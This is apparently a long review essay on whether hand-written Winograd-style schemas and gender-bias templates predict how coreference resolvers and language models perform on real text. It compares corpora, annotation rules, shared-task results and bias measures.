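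On KnowRef-60K the combination scored 77%, ten points below Maverick, and Porada and Cheung say it is not clear why. The rule is a likely reason. KnowRef sentences usually mention each person once before the pronoun, so the rule sends most of them to Llama, the weaker system on that set. The rule also sends most schemas to Llama, but Llama is the stronger system on those.

### How much the reversal proves

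Llama 3.1 came out in mid-2024, and current models are far more capable. Porada and Cheung expected accuracy on real pronouns to rise with model size, and did not argue that language models were incapable of the task. A newer model might beat Maverick on every set in the table, which would close the six-point gap on PreCo. The assumption would still be false, because it applies to any two systems, and a single well-measured reversal is enough to show that a lead on schemas does not guarantee a lead on real text.

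Perhaps nobody believed that success on schemas guarantees success on real text. In the later thesis, Porada concedes that the assumption could be called an oversimplification of what researchers think, but replies that it captures a common habit of reading success on hard cases as a sign of success in general. A weaker version, that a lead on schemas is good evidence of a lead elsewhere, fares better. It held for dcoref but failed for Maverick on all five attested sets, and nothing in the schema scores indicated that it would fail.

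The main comparison also used only one style of prompt. A better one might have raised Llama's scores on the corpora, since the choice of prompt clearly mattered in the comparison with dcoref. But it is less clear why the wording of a question would remove Llama's lead only on real text and not on schemas. When Porada and Cheung trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama further on the WinoGrande items and the students' pairs, the contrast between schemas and real text became even sharper.

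Maverick's training is a more serious complication. The model was trained on OntoNotes, which is annotated in much the same way as some of the tests. The OntoNotes test set also shares much of its vocabulary with the training set. When Porada and Cheung used a version of Maverick trained on PreCo instead, its accuracy on OntoNotes was only 71%, 25 points below the original version and 16 below Llama. Part of the drop may be due to corpora defining coreference differently.

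Maverick's advantage depended on what it had trained on, so the table does not show that supervised resolvers in general handle real pronouns better than language models. Yet familiarity with the annotation can't explain the whole lead, because the OntoNotes version also won clearly on PreCo and GAP, which other people had annotated for other purposes. The reason for Maverick's lead matters a great deal to somebody who wants to know whether schemas and corpora measure the same ability, though it may not matter to somebody choosing a system.

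Llama's training text may also have included some of the schemas, but its lead was largest on WinoGrande, which seems to have almost no overlap with that text.

Finally, the two-choice format means that neither system has to find the candidates itself. It also excludes any pronoun whose antecedent is more than two sentences back or appears under two different names in the passage. These restrictions probably helped Llama more than Maverick, since the smaller Llama did badly when it had to write out its answers. A more realistic test might well have shown a larger gap.

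### Knowledge that helped on schemas

Nine years before Porada and Cheung's experiment, Peng, Khashabi and Roth (2015), in *Solving Hard Coreference Problems*, took a resolver designed for general corpora and added the kind of knowledge that schemas require. One of their examples is "A bird perched on the limb and it bent." To resolve "it", a reader needs to know that limbs bend more often than birds do.

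They collected this knowledge by counting how often each noun appeared as the subject or object of each verb in about 4.1 million documents, and used the logarithm of the count as a score. They also counted pairs of verbs that shared a participant. These pairs help with "Bill was robbed by John, so the officer arrested him", because the person who robs is more likely to be arrested than the person who is robbed. They recorded the connecting word as well, since replacing "so" with "although" would change the answer. They took further scores from Wikipedia, web searches and lists of positive and negative words.

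Peng and colleagues turned the clear cases into constraints instead of mixing these scores in with the resolver's other evidence. If "limb" scored higher than "bird" by more than a set threshold, the resolver could not choose the bird over the limb as the referent of "it". They reasoned that ordinary training would give such knowledge too little weight because each piece is so rarely relevant.

The original resolver scored 53.3% on Rahman and Ng's sentence pairs, little better than guessing. The new one scored 76.8%, also beating the 73.1% scored by a program Rahman and Ng had trained specifically for those pairs. Peng and colleagues claimed only that the new resolver matched the best systems of the time on standard corpora. An improvement of more than 23 points on schema-like sentences brought no comparable improvement on real text.

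A level score averaged over a general corpus can't establish that the knowledge was useless outside the schemas. If schema-like pronouns made up 2% of the cases in a corpus, and the resolver improved on them by the full 23.5 points, its overall accuracy would rise by less than half a point. We would therefore expect a level score whether the knowledge worked well on the rare cases in the corpus or worked only on sentences that students had written to require it. A separate score for the ambiguous pronouns in the corpus would distinguish these two possibilities.

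### Language models on whole documents

The most demanding recent comparisons come from an annual competition in multilingual coreference resolution. The organisers give every team the same annotated texts, which include news, fiction, conversation and parts of the Bible. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025) describes schemas and their descendants as an "overly narrow view" of the task. That year the organisers added a separate track for language models to see how well they would do on the whole task.

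*Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports the following year's results. The scores below are averages over 22 datasets in 17 languages for 2025 and 27 datasets in 19 languages for 2026.

| System | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialised resolver | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Best language model with extra training on the task | 63.0 | 74.3 |
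| Best language model with only a prompt and examples | 61.7 | 46.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | 56.0 | 54.5 |

These figures are averages of three F1 scores, not accuracies. They measure how well a system finds every relevant expression, including names and descriptions as well as pronouns, and sorts them into groups. In languages such as Spanish and Czech, the system also has to detect where the writer has left out a pronoun.

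Results on the GUM corpus show why comparing scores directly would be misleading. Maverick got 90% of the items right on OntoGUM, a reformatted version of GUM, when it had two candidates to choose from. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 77.4 on GUM itself. These scores don't show that Maverick is the better resolver, because the winner's task involved much more than choosing between two candidates.

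Scores are comparable within each year, and the gap between the best specialised resolver and the best language model shrank from 12.9 points to 2.8. On English, the gap had almost closed by 2026. The best language model scored 76.9 on GUM, half a point behind the best resolver, and led by a tenth of a point on a corpus of literary fiction. These results supported a warning from Novák and colleagues in 2025 against dismissing language models. They gave that warning partly because the winning resolver had been tuned for these datasets for years, while the language models had had only months.

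But the language model that closed the gap had trained on the competition's own annotated texts. Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on all the datasets together and then on each one separately. This made it a supervised resolver built on a language model, much like Maverick. Its success shows that language models can learn the task from annotated text, but not that success on schemas carries over to real text without such training.

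Their preliminary experiments, on a much smaller Gemma model, show how much a score can depend on things other than understanding. Replacing the long, explicit tags the model used to mark its answers with short ones raised its average score from 45.3 to 51.0. Marking only the main word of each expression and numbering the people and things more simply raised it to 54.4. Further training on each dataset separately raised it to 61.4, although a similar amount of extra training on all the datasets together raised it to 60.2.

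The small model also had trouble with differences between annotators' rules. In one French literary corpus, the annotators marked only certain kinds of person and thing, about 14 expressions per 100 words or punctuation marks. In another, they marked about 28. After training on both, the model marked 64% too many expressions in the first corpus and 28% too few in the second. A careful human reader who did not know the two sets of rules would lose points in the same way, however well they understood the pronouns.

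This particularly handicaps models that receive only a prompt and a few examples, which are the models whose schema scores attract attention. In 2025 the best of them was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 61.7. It beat every other system by more than ten points on Ancient Hebrew, where it also marked almost exactly as many expressions as the annotators (2,327 against 2,312), while all the other systems marked fewer.

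In 2026 the only entry of this kind used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and scored 46.2, below the organisers' baseline. On average it found only 54% of the expressions the annotators had linked, compared with 87% for the winner. Novák and colleagues report that it was also notably weak on omitted pronouns. A model cannot link an expression it hasn't marked, so the low score is weak evidence of how well Haiku would choose between two candidates for "she".

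A search found no results for the leading models of late 2026, either in this competition or on Porada and Cheung's two-choice tests. Running those models on the two-choice tests would take little work, since Porada and Cheung have published the code that prepares the tests, and it would show whether the reversal between schemas and real text still occurs with newer models.

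## Do tests on real text agree with one another?

Maverick did much worse on OntoNotes when it was trained on PreCo than when it was trained on OntoNotes, though both corpora consist of real text. The correct answers come from annotators following rules about what counts as coreference, and these rules differ between corpora. A resolver can therefore link the same two words and be right in one corpus but wrong in another. The comparison with schemas overlooked this difference and treated all the tests on real text as measuring one ability.

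### One sentence, three sets of answers

*ezCoref* (Gupta, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a news text whose writer suggests that "we" need a CIA version of the Miranda warning, the statement of rights that American police read to suspects. The warning begins "You have the right to conceal your coup intentions", and the reason is that "we may rat on you".

The OntoNotes annotators left all five pronouns unmarked, because their rules exclude pronouns used generically, as when "you" means anyone. The ARRAU annotators marked all five but linked none, reasoning that generic pronouns do not refer to anybody. Gupta and colleagues recruited paid workers online and gave them only brief training. These workers linked the two uses of "we" to each other, and linked "you", "your" and "you" together.

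A resolver that copied the workers' links would get full marks when scored against their answers and none when scored against the other two sets. The annotators all understood the sentence and differed only over whether a "you" that means anyone refers to somebody.

Similar differences affect many other expressions. The table draws on comparisons by Gupta and colleagues and by Chen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *PreCo*.

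| Do the rules call for this? | OntoNotes | PreCo | ARRAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link "parents" to a later "parents", meaning parents in general | No, only to a pronoun or a phrase like "the parents" | Yes | Yes |
| Mark expressions that have no partner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Link "John" to "a good teacher" in "John is a good teacher" | No | Yes | With a separate label |
| Link "John" to "a linguist I know" in "John, a linguist I know" | With a separate label | Yes | No |

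Zeldes (2021), in *Can we Fix the Scope for Coreference?*, writes that the OntoNotes project wanted its annotators to agree at least 90% of the time, so it concentrated on cases that people found easy to agree on. One drawback is that its rules omit some links for reasons unrelated to meaning. Zeldes compares two annotations of a recorded conversation in which a speaker keeps mentioning "a random guy". The rules of another corpus, GUM, put all the mentions in one group. The OntoNotes rules leave out some mentions and split the rest into two groups, as if there were two random guys.

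Singletons, expressions that don't corefer with any other expression in the document, make up 50.8% of the mentions in PreCo. If a corpus leaves them unmarked, it is hard to tell whether a resolver failed to detect an expression or detected it but failed to link it. Chen and colleagues separated the two errors by giving a resolver trained on 2,500 PreCo documents a perfect list of mentions. Its F1 rose from 77.3 to 81.6, so about four-fifths of its original shortfall from 100 was due to linking.

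Annotators also disagree about where an expression begins and ends. Some mark the "wheat" in "wheat fields" as a separate mention, while others mark only the whole phrase. If a scorer requires identical boundaries, a resolver can identify the right thing and still be marked wrong. To avoid this, Gupta and colleagues counted two expressions as the same if their main words matched.

A corpus's rules can even decide what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In the line "Fog up the river, where it flows among green aits and meadows", from Dickens's *Bleak House*, "it" could be the fog or the river, and the workers disagreed about which. LitBank, the corpus that contains this passage, gives the river as the answer because its rules cover only certain kinds of things, such as people, places and vehicles, and not fog. A system that chose the fog would lose marks even though careful readers also read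 the line that way.

Other differences come from annotation mistakes. Gupta and colleagues had workers annotate 240 passages from seven corpora after teaching them only the points common to all seven. On fiction, 98% of the workers' decisions matched the expert annotation in GUM, but only 78% matched the annotation in Phrase Detectives, a corpus annotated largely by players of an online game. A linguist checked the disagreements and found that many were links the Phrase Detectives annotators had missed.

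### Contestedness and convergent validity

Porada uses two terms from the social sciences for these problems. An ability is contested if people define it in competing ways, as the makers of these corpora do with coreference. Tests that are meant to measure the same thing have convergent validity if their results agree, and in particular if they rank systems in the same order. Two accurate thermometers will agree on which of two rooms is warmer, even if one shows Celsius and the other Fahrenheit.

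Two corpora built on different definitions will still rank systems in the same order if they differ only over cases that every system handles equally well. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

### Four systems and seven corpora

Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, and Porada's thesis restates it. They trained three copies of the supervised resolver LingMess, one each on OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives. They also used LinkAppend, a 13-billion-parameter resolver that its developers had trained on OntoNotes. They tested the models on text from the three training corpora and from OntoGUM, LitBank, ARRAU and MMC (television transcripts).

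To see where the scores came from, they calculated F1 separately for four kinds of mention that the corpora treat differently. They used a measure called B³, which works mention by mention. If *E* is the group of mentions that annotators put a mention in, and *E′* is the group the system put it in, then for that mention

recall = |*E* ∩ *E′*| ÷ |*E*|  and  precision = |*E* ∩ *E′*| ÷ |*E′*|

Suppose an article mentions Chen five times, and a resolver groups three of those mentions with one mention of somebody else. Each of the three has a recall of 3/5 and a precision of 3/4. F1 is calculated from the average recall and average precision over all mentions, or over all mentions of one kind.

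These are the results on PreCo's test set for two of the LingMess copies:

| Kind of mention | Number | Trained on PreCo | Trained on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,983 | 76.3 | 64.2 |
| Generic, such as "trees" | 3,520 | 70.5 | 12.0 |
| Noun modifying a noun, such as "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities" | 2,163 | 77.1 | 5.0 |
| Overlapping its partner, as in "he himself" | 1,760 | 55.9 | 11.6 |
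| Joined to its partner by "to be" | 1,410 | 63.7 | 0.8 |

The four special kinds make up about a third of the mentions. F1 scores do not average exactly, but a rough weighting suggests these mentions could account for the entire 12-point difference between the copies. The copy trained on OntoNotes learned from annotation that mostly omits such links, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether it could have learned to make them.

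The effect of the rules is even clearer in the results on OntoNotes. On generic mentions, the copy trained on PreCo had a recall of 53% and a precision of 8%, compared with 47% and 64% for the copy trained on OntoNotes itself. The PreCo copy found slightly more of the links the annotators wanted, but it also made many that their rules exclude. For example, it linked "One of the two honorable guests in the studio" to the professor named later in the sentence, which is correct under PreCo's rules but an error under those of OntoNotes.

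The rankings agreed more than one might expect from these differences. The next table gives the usual average of three F1 scores for each copy of LingMess.

| Test corpus | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo | Trained on Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 80.9 | 55.4 | 43.3 |
| OntoGUM | 66.7 | 52.9 | 48.9 |
| PreCo | 64.5 | 77.1 | 50.8 |
| Phrase Detectives | 70.8 | 60.9 | 44.3 |
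| LitBank | 65.5 | 50.9 | 36.6 |
| ARRAU | 59.4 | 53.5 | 38.1 |
| MMC | 61.4 | 55.6 | 45.2 |

The copies rank in the same order on six of the seven corpora. The exception is PreCo, where the copy trained on PreCo comes first. The copy trained on Phrase Detectives ranks last on all seven, even on its own corpus, where experts annotated the test documents but players supplied the training data.

The copy with the best overall score can still do much worse than others on one kind of mention. The OntoNotes copy leads on ARRAU as a whole, but it scores only 7.3 on ARRAU's generic mentions, while the PreCo copy scores 48.4 and the Phrase Detectives copy 40.2. The OntoNotes copy would therefore be a poor choice for collecting everything a text says about trees in general.

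Porada and colleagues give one example of two different designs switching rank between corpora. LinkAppend beat the OntoNotes version of LingMess on six corpora but lost on LitBank, by 64.3 to 65.5. They suggest that LingMess tends to mark fewer mentions, which would help on a corpus that annotates only some kinds of entities. They did not test this explanation, and a gap of 1.2 points on ten documents could easily be due to chance. The scores for separate kinds of mentions are much stronger evidence that definitions affect results.

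### How much progress remains with an equal language model?

Disagreement between corpora is one reason to be careful with a rising score. Newer resolvers also usually contain newer language models, so a better score may have nothing to do with the resolver's own design. Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024) rebuilt five resolvers to separate the effect of the language model from that of the design, and reported the results in *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*. Porada's thesis also includes this work.

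Four of the five systems use a language model to turn the words of a text into lists of numbers, which another component uses to decide on links. The researchers gave all four the same language model, DeBERTa, and chose each one's training length and component sizes from the same range of options. This mattered because earlier researchers had trained the oldest design, C2F, for 20 passes through the data and LingMess for 129.

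| Resolver | Published score on OntoNotes | OntoNotes, same language model | OntoGUM, same language model | GAP, same language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2F (2018) | 76.9 | 81.2 | 66.9 | 78.1 |
| S2E (2021) | 80.3 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 79.9 |
| WLC (2021) | 81.0 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| LingMess (2023) | 81.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 79.4 |

The published scores come from the test portion of OntoNotes and the new scores from the development portion, so the gaps between resolvers are more informative than the scores themselves. LingMess led C2F by 4.5 points in the published results and by 0.5 in the new ones, where both used the same language model. Most of the improvement that seemed to come from better design had come from better language models and longer training.

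The table also shows a clearer conflict between rankings than the LitBank result. LingMess leads on OntoNotes, C2F leads on OntoGUM but is last on GAP, and S2E leads on GAP but is last on OntoNotes. Since GAP consists of ambiguous pronouns, the OntoNotes average did not predict which of these four models would handle such pronouns best. The differences are small, at most 1.8 points, though each leader's margin was statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold.

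Whether the oldest design does best on new kinds of text also depends on the size of the language model. With a smaller DeBERTa, and without the wider choice of settings, LingMess led on all three tests and beat C2F by 2.2 points on OntoNotes. Better design may matter more when the language model is weaker.

The fifth resolver, LinkAppend, writes out its links as text and needs a different type of language model, so the researchers could match it to the others only in size. With 582 million parameters it scored 66.2 on OntoNotes, 15 points below a LingMess of about the same size, though its 13-billion-parameter version had the highest published score of the five, 83.3. Porada and colleagues concluded that designs like LingMess are more accurate at equal size, but they tested this only up to 1.5 billion parameters, so their results don't rule out a different order at the much larger sizes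 now common.

For someone choosing a resolver, a gain from a better language model is as useful as any other. But a researcher who credits that gain to a new way of linking mentions will be wrong about its cause. Porada calls this a failure of discriminant validity, meaning that a score varies with something it was not supposed to measure.

### Separating the causes of a lower score

When a resolver does worse on a new corpus, the corpus may define coreference differently, its texts may be of an unfamiliar kind, or the resolver may lack an ability that both corpora require. Most comparisons change several things at once. Chen and colleagues, for instance, got an F1 of 81.5 on PreCo from a resolver design that had scored 70.4 on OntoNotes. They thought vocabulary was probably the reason, since only 0.8% of the words in PreCo's test documents are missing from its training documents, compared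 with 2.1% in OntoNotes. But PreCo also has 13 times as many training documents and a broader definition of coreference. The resolver scored 77.3 with only 2,500 training documents, so quantity explains only part of the difference. The comparison can't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of the definition.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the kind of text by keeping the definition and changing the documents. *OntoGUM* (Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes, 2021) made this possible by automatically converting GUM's annotations to the OntoNotes rules. The OntoNotes copy of LingMess scored 80.9 on OntoNotes and 66.7 on OntoGUM, a fall of 14 points under nominally the same definition. A companion paper, *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (2021), reports that even dcoref, the rule-based resolver, lost more than 18 points. A resolver trained on OntoNotes did much better on kinds of text where pronouns made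 up more than half the mentions, such as conversation and fiction, than on those where they made up less than 30%, such as news and academic writing.

Part of the 14 points may still come from the annotation. The conversion removed links between an expression and a pronoun inside it, such as "itself" in "the bed itself". Porada and colleagues found that LinkAppend lost marks for making several such links, which they considered correct.

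The reverse experiment keeps the documents and changes the definition. GUM and OntoGUM contain the same texts, so researchers could score one resolver's output against both sets of answers, and any difference in score would come from the definitions alone. Reporting precision and recall separately would also help. If recall stays high but precision falls sharply, as with the PreCo copy's generic mentions, the resolver is probably following a different definition. If both fall sharply, the cause could be a different definition or a lack of ability.

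Researchers can test for a lack of ability by looking at cases that every set of annotation rules treats alike. In nearly all these corpora, a "she" that refers to a particular named woman is such a case, which makes this approach useful for studying ambiguous pronouns. If a resolver gets such a pronoun wrong in a familiar kind of text, and readers find it easy, neither the annotation rules nor the kind of text is likely to explain the error. However, Porada and colleagues warn that these cases are not always easy to identify, because annotators can disagree about whether a phrase is generic.

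### Is one fixed definition enough?

A defender of OntoNotes could reply that this matters little, because a test's definition has to be applied consistently but doesn't have to be the only reasonable one. If two resolvers are tested on the same documents under the same rules, the one that scores higher is better at that task.

Porada and colleagues answer that a ranking is also a measurement, and that it raises the same questions about what is being measured. They are right, but a fixed definition is still enough for comparing systems within one corpus, and for a user who wants the same links that the corpus contains. The large gaps between copies of LingMess also suggest that a system with a big lead on one corpus often keeps it on another. The controlled comparison showed that a lead of half a point is less reliable, and published improvements are often of that size.

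The reply also depends on annotators applying the definition consistently, but Zeldes found exceptions in OntoNotes. The rules forbid linking a year inside a longer date, yet annotators linked "2005" in one date to "the same year" in another, presumably because the connection was too obvious to ignore. They left other such cases unlinked. In the Chinese part of the corpus, the rules list the word for "society" as generic, but annotators linked it 44 times.

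Zeldes proposes that annotators should also mark the disputed cases and give each kind its own label. Users could then remove the kinds they don't want, which is much easier than adding links that nobody has marked. Researchers could also score one system under several definitions. However, annotators would agree less on the hard cases. The GUM corpus already works largely this way, and its student annotators reached an F1 of 86 against the final, corrected version. They made few false links but missed about one in five of the true links.

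## Do hand-written tests of gender bias predict bias in realistic text?

The evidence so far on whether schemas predict performance on real text mostly compares accuracies. Researchers have also adapted schemas to measure gender stereotyping, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman, and several have compared the results with those from more realistic text. These comparisons use different sentences and scores from the accuracy comparisons, and mostly different systems, so they are a largely separate test of the same question.

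### Two pronouns, one answer

In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician, and "she" would too. In an ordinary schema, changing the word changes the answer, but here the answer should stay the same. If a system changes its answer when only the pronoun changes, it must have responded to the pronoun's gender.

The sentence comes from WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. They call a sentence pro-stereotypical if the pronoun has the gender of most people in that occupation, and anti-stereotypical otherwise. Since 38% of American physicians in their statistics were women, the "he" version is pro-stereotypical. On test sentences like this one, a neural resolver from 2017 had an F1 of 74.9 on the pro-stereotypical versions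 and 47.7 on the anti-stereotypical ones. The gap was smaller, at 11.3 points, on sentences where grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The developer talked to the cashier and invited him for a cup of coffee."

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced Winogender, which has 720 sentences built from 120 templates. One sentence is "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Other versions use "he" and "they". In a second template, the pronoun refers to the paramedic, who knew it was too late. When people checked the sentences, a majority gave the intended answer for 718 of the 720. A rule-based resolver gave different answers to the "he" and "she" versions 68% of the time, and a neural one did so 13% of the time. None of the three resolvers tested linked a female pronoun to "manager", although 38.5%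 of American managers were women.

Both teams warned that a system can pass their test and still be biased. In an early check on real text, Zhao and colleagues replaced the names in part of OntoNotes with codes, swapped the gendered words and ran two resolvers again. The neural resolver's F1 fell from 66.4 to 65.9, and an older resolver's F1 fell from 61.3 to 60.3. They concluded that systems often don't rely on stereotypes when they have enough other evidence.

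The small drop could also mean that OntoNotes contains few sentences like those in WinoBias. Suppose 2% of its links resembled the physician sentence and all of them were pro-stereotypical before the swap. A 27-point gap on those links would lower the overall score by about half a point, which matches the neural resolver's drop. An average over a general corpus can therefore hide stereotyping, just as it can hide failure on ambiguous pronouns.

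### What WinoPron repaired

In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found several faults in Winogender. Of its 120 templates, 89 use subject forms such as "he", 27 use possessives such as "his", and only four use object forms such as "him". 17% of the templates need rewording before they work with singular "they", because English requires "he was" but "they were". Some contain typos.

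A more serious fault is that some pairs differ before the pronoun as well as after it. In one pair, a counselor discloses something to a patient in one sentence, and the patient discloses something to the counselor in the other. The pronoun refers to the person disclosing in both sentences, so a system that always picks whoever is mentioned first would get both right, even though the pair should expose that strategy.

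WinoPron has 360 templates, split equally among the three forms, and the two sentences in each pair are identical up to the pronoun. Each template works with "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun. Across nine systems, scores were about ten F1 points lower on average than on Winogender, and LingMess fell from 85.5 to 64.4. The repairs don't account for the whole drop, because LingMess almost never resolved "xe", which Winogender did not include.

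Gautam and colleagues also listed the occupations for which the SpanBERT resolver seemed biased towards or against each pronoun. For its larger version, the lists for "her" as an object and "her" as a possessive shared no occupations. They suggest that each grammatical form has its own biases. But each occupation has only one pair of templates per form, so the wording of a single pair could also produce this result. They acknowledge this limit and call for realistic tests alongside controlled ones.

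### Captains and nurses in real sentences

Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, looked for real-world sentences similar to those in WinoBias and Winogender. They studied the two test sets and wrote 14 syntactic patterns, each linking an occupation to a pronoun that probably refers to it. One pattern finds phrases such as *an officer who distinguished himself*. They searched Wikipedia, medical abstracts and Covid-19 research papers for these patterns, and kept sentences whose occupation was on a list of 183.

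The resulting dataset, BUG, has 108,419 sentences, of which about 54,000 are stereotypical, 30,000 anti-stereotypical and 24,500 neutral. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by three to one. GAP was built with equal numbers of each, but Levy and colleagues left the full set unbalanced and published a balanced subset separately.

Annotators checked about 1,700 sentences and judged 85% of the labels correct. A typical error occurs in a sentence about Ann's right to decide: "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right ..." The pattern links "her" to the physician instead of Ann.

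Levy and colleagues first tested three translation systems on eight languages with gendered words for occupations. A Spanish translation, for example, should use the feminine "doctora" if the English sentence calls the doctor "she". In all 24 combinations of system and language, scores were 12 to 24 points higher on stereotypical sentences. They were also 15 to 55 points higher for masculine pronouns than for feminine ones.

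The wrong labels probably exaggerate the first gap. A translation system that made Ann's physician a man would be penalized for stereotyping, though nothing in the sentence makes the physician a woman. If 15% of the labels in each group were wrong in this way, and a system always chose the stereotypical gender in those sentences, that alone would create a 15-point gap. Real systems are unlikely to be so consistent, but the size of the gap is still less certain than one would expect from the number of sentences.

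The coreference results avoid this problem because they use only the human-checked sentences. SpanBERT scored 65.1 overall and did 6.0 points better on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. Training it on BUG's anti-stereotypical sentences narrowed the gap to 2.9 points and lowered the overall score by one point.

Levy and colleagues noted that the translation gaps were similar to those in earlier work on schemas, while SpanBERT's gap was smaller than the 13.5 points reported for an older resolver on part of WinoBias. The SpanBERT comparison changes both the resolver and the sentences, so it can't show which reduced the gap.

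### The same resolvers on both kinds of sentence

Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, removed that difficulty by running two resolvers on sentences from WinoBias and Winogender and on human-checked sentences from BUG. They also recruited 33 people online. Each participant saw a sentence for 75%, 50% or 25% of their usual reading time, then answered a question such as "What is the gender of the cashier?"

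The table gives the gap in points between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, followed by the accuracy on each.

| Who answered | Gap, constructed | Gap, attested | Accuracy on constructed, pro / anti | Accuracy on attested, pro / anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 75% of reading time | 0.1 | 5.0 | 89.8% / 89.7% | 87.8% / 82.8% |
| People, 50% | 1.2 | 6.5 | 88.8% / 87.6% | 85.7% / 79.1% |
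| People, 25% | 0.2 | 6.9 | 78.7% / 78.5% | 82.6% / 75.7% |
| SpanBERT | 13.1 | 2.2 | 86.5% / 73.4% | 62.2% / 60.0% |
| S2E | 13.6 | 2.4 | 91.3% / 77.7% | 61.7% / 59.3% |

The resolvers look far more biased than people on the constructed sentences, but less biased than people on the sentences from real text. Lior and Stanovsky suggest that people may have learned how the repetitive constructed sentences work and stopped relying on stereotypes.

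The resolvers' small gaps on real sentences are not clear evidence of fairness, since both resolvers got about two in five of those sentences wrong. A resolver that fails to detect an occupation will miss its link to the pronoun, whatever the pronoun's gender. BUG sentences also usually mention only one person, while WinoBias sentences include a second person whose job often fits the stereotype better, which makes a wrong choice more likely.

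The attested test was also small, with 431 pro-stereotypical sentences and 271 anti-stereotypical ones, so the margin of error on SpanBERT's 2.2-point gap is about seven points. The result is therefore consistent with the six-point gap that Levy and colleagues measured. The gap's 11-point fall from constructed to attested sentences is a little larger than its own margin of error, which is about eight points. Schemas therefore probably overstate the gap in sentences like BUG's, but the evidence is too thin to reliably estimate one gap from the other.

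### How much depends on the verb

Researchers often test general language models for gender bias by giving them the start of a sentence, such as "The metalsmith said that", and comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The model doesn't have to resolve a pronoun. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) tried 17 such templates on GPT-2 models, filling each with many professions.

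The average difference between the two probabilities was 0.006 for "wanted that" and 0.266 for "drove because". Replacing the profession with "person" in the templates left between 56% and 77% of the difference, depending on model size. A large part of the score therefore came from the template and the models' general preference for "he", and had little to do with the profession.

Alnegheimish and colleagues also adapted definitions from Wikipedia into prompts such as "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". The difference in probability between "he" and "she" was much smaller on these prompts, at 0.04 to 0.06 compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for the templates. This doesn't prove that GPT-2 was less biased on them, because the difference also shrinks when a model gives both pronouns a low probability. For example, "he" was about twice as likely as "she" after "wanted that"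 and only 1.5 times as likely after "cried because", yet the difference was far higher after "cried because", at 0.083. The researchers caution against calling either kind of prompt more accurate.

Newer models still have this sensitivity to wording. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that making the input text more or less formal significantly changed the bias scores of several large language models.

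### Bedtime stories, personas and English exercises

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison with realistic use. It tests seven models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM) using the 40 occupations from WinoBias.

For the short tests, the researchers asked each model whom the pronoun in a WinoBias sentence referred to, and measured how likely the model was to continue "accountant is" with a male or female word. For the realistic tests, each model wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, descriptions of imaginary product users, and short paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation on each task, and the researchers counted the pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman.

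They defined bias in three ways. Let *m* and *f* be the shares of male and female results for an occupation, and *s* and *a* the shares that follow and contradict its stereotype. Averaging over the occupations,

neutrality = average of |*m* − *f*|

skew = average of (*m* − *f*)

stereotype = average of (*s* − *a*)

The neutrality, skew and stereotype scores can differ sharply. A model that made every character a man would score 1 on neutrality and skew, but it would score 0 on stereotype because men are the majority in only half of the occupations. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1 on neutrality and stereotype but 0 on skew. For WinoBias, *s* and *a* were instead the probabilities of the right answer in the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions.

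Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on all three short measures but on only two of the nine corresponding writing measures. A model picked at random would be the least biased on three of those nine, on average.

In the published version, *Bias in Language Models* (2025), the researchers dropped the WinoBias question and used "accountant is" for all three measures. They then ranked the seven models on each short measure and on the matching writing measure. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.

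| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The model that looked least biased on a short measure was never the least biased on the matching writing measure. Picking one of the seven models at random would be right about one time in seven.

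### Noise, definitions or a real failure

With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Even the highest correlation in the table, 0.57, is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.35 to 0.93. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make a short test moderately useful, about one comparison in seven would still be negative. Reliably detecting a correlation of that size would take about 30 models, preferably from more than two families.

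The study tests too few models, and writing more stories would not solve this. Each Llama 2 score on a writing task is already based on up to 1,200 texts, so random variation between texts gives a margin of error of at most about 0.06 on the skew and stereotype scales, which run from −1 to 1.

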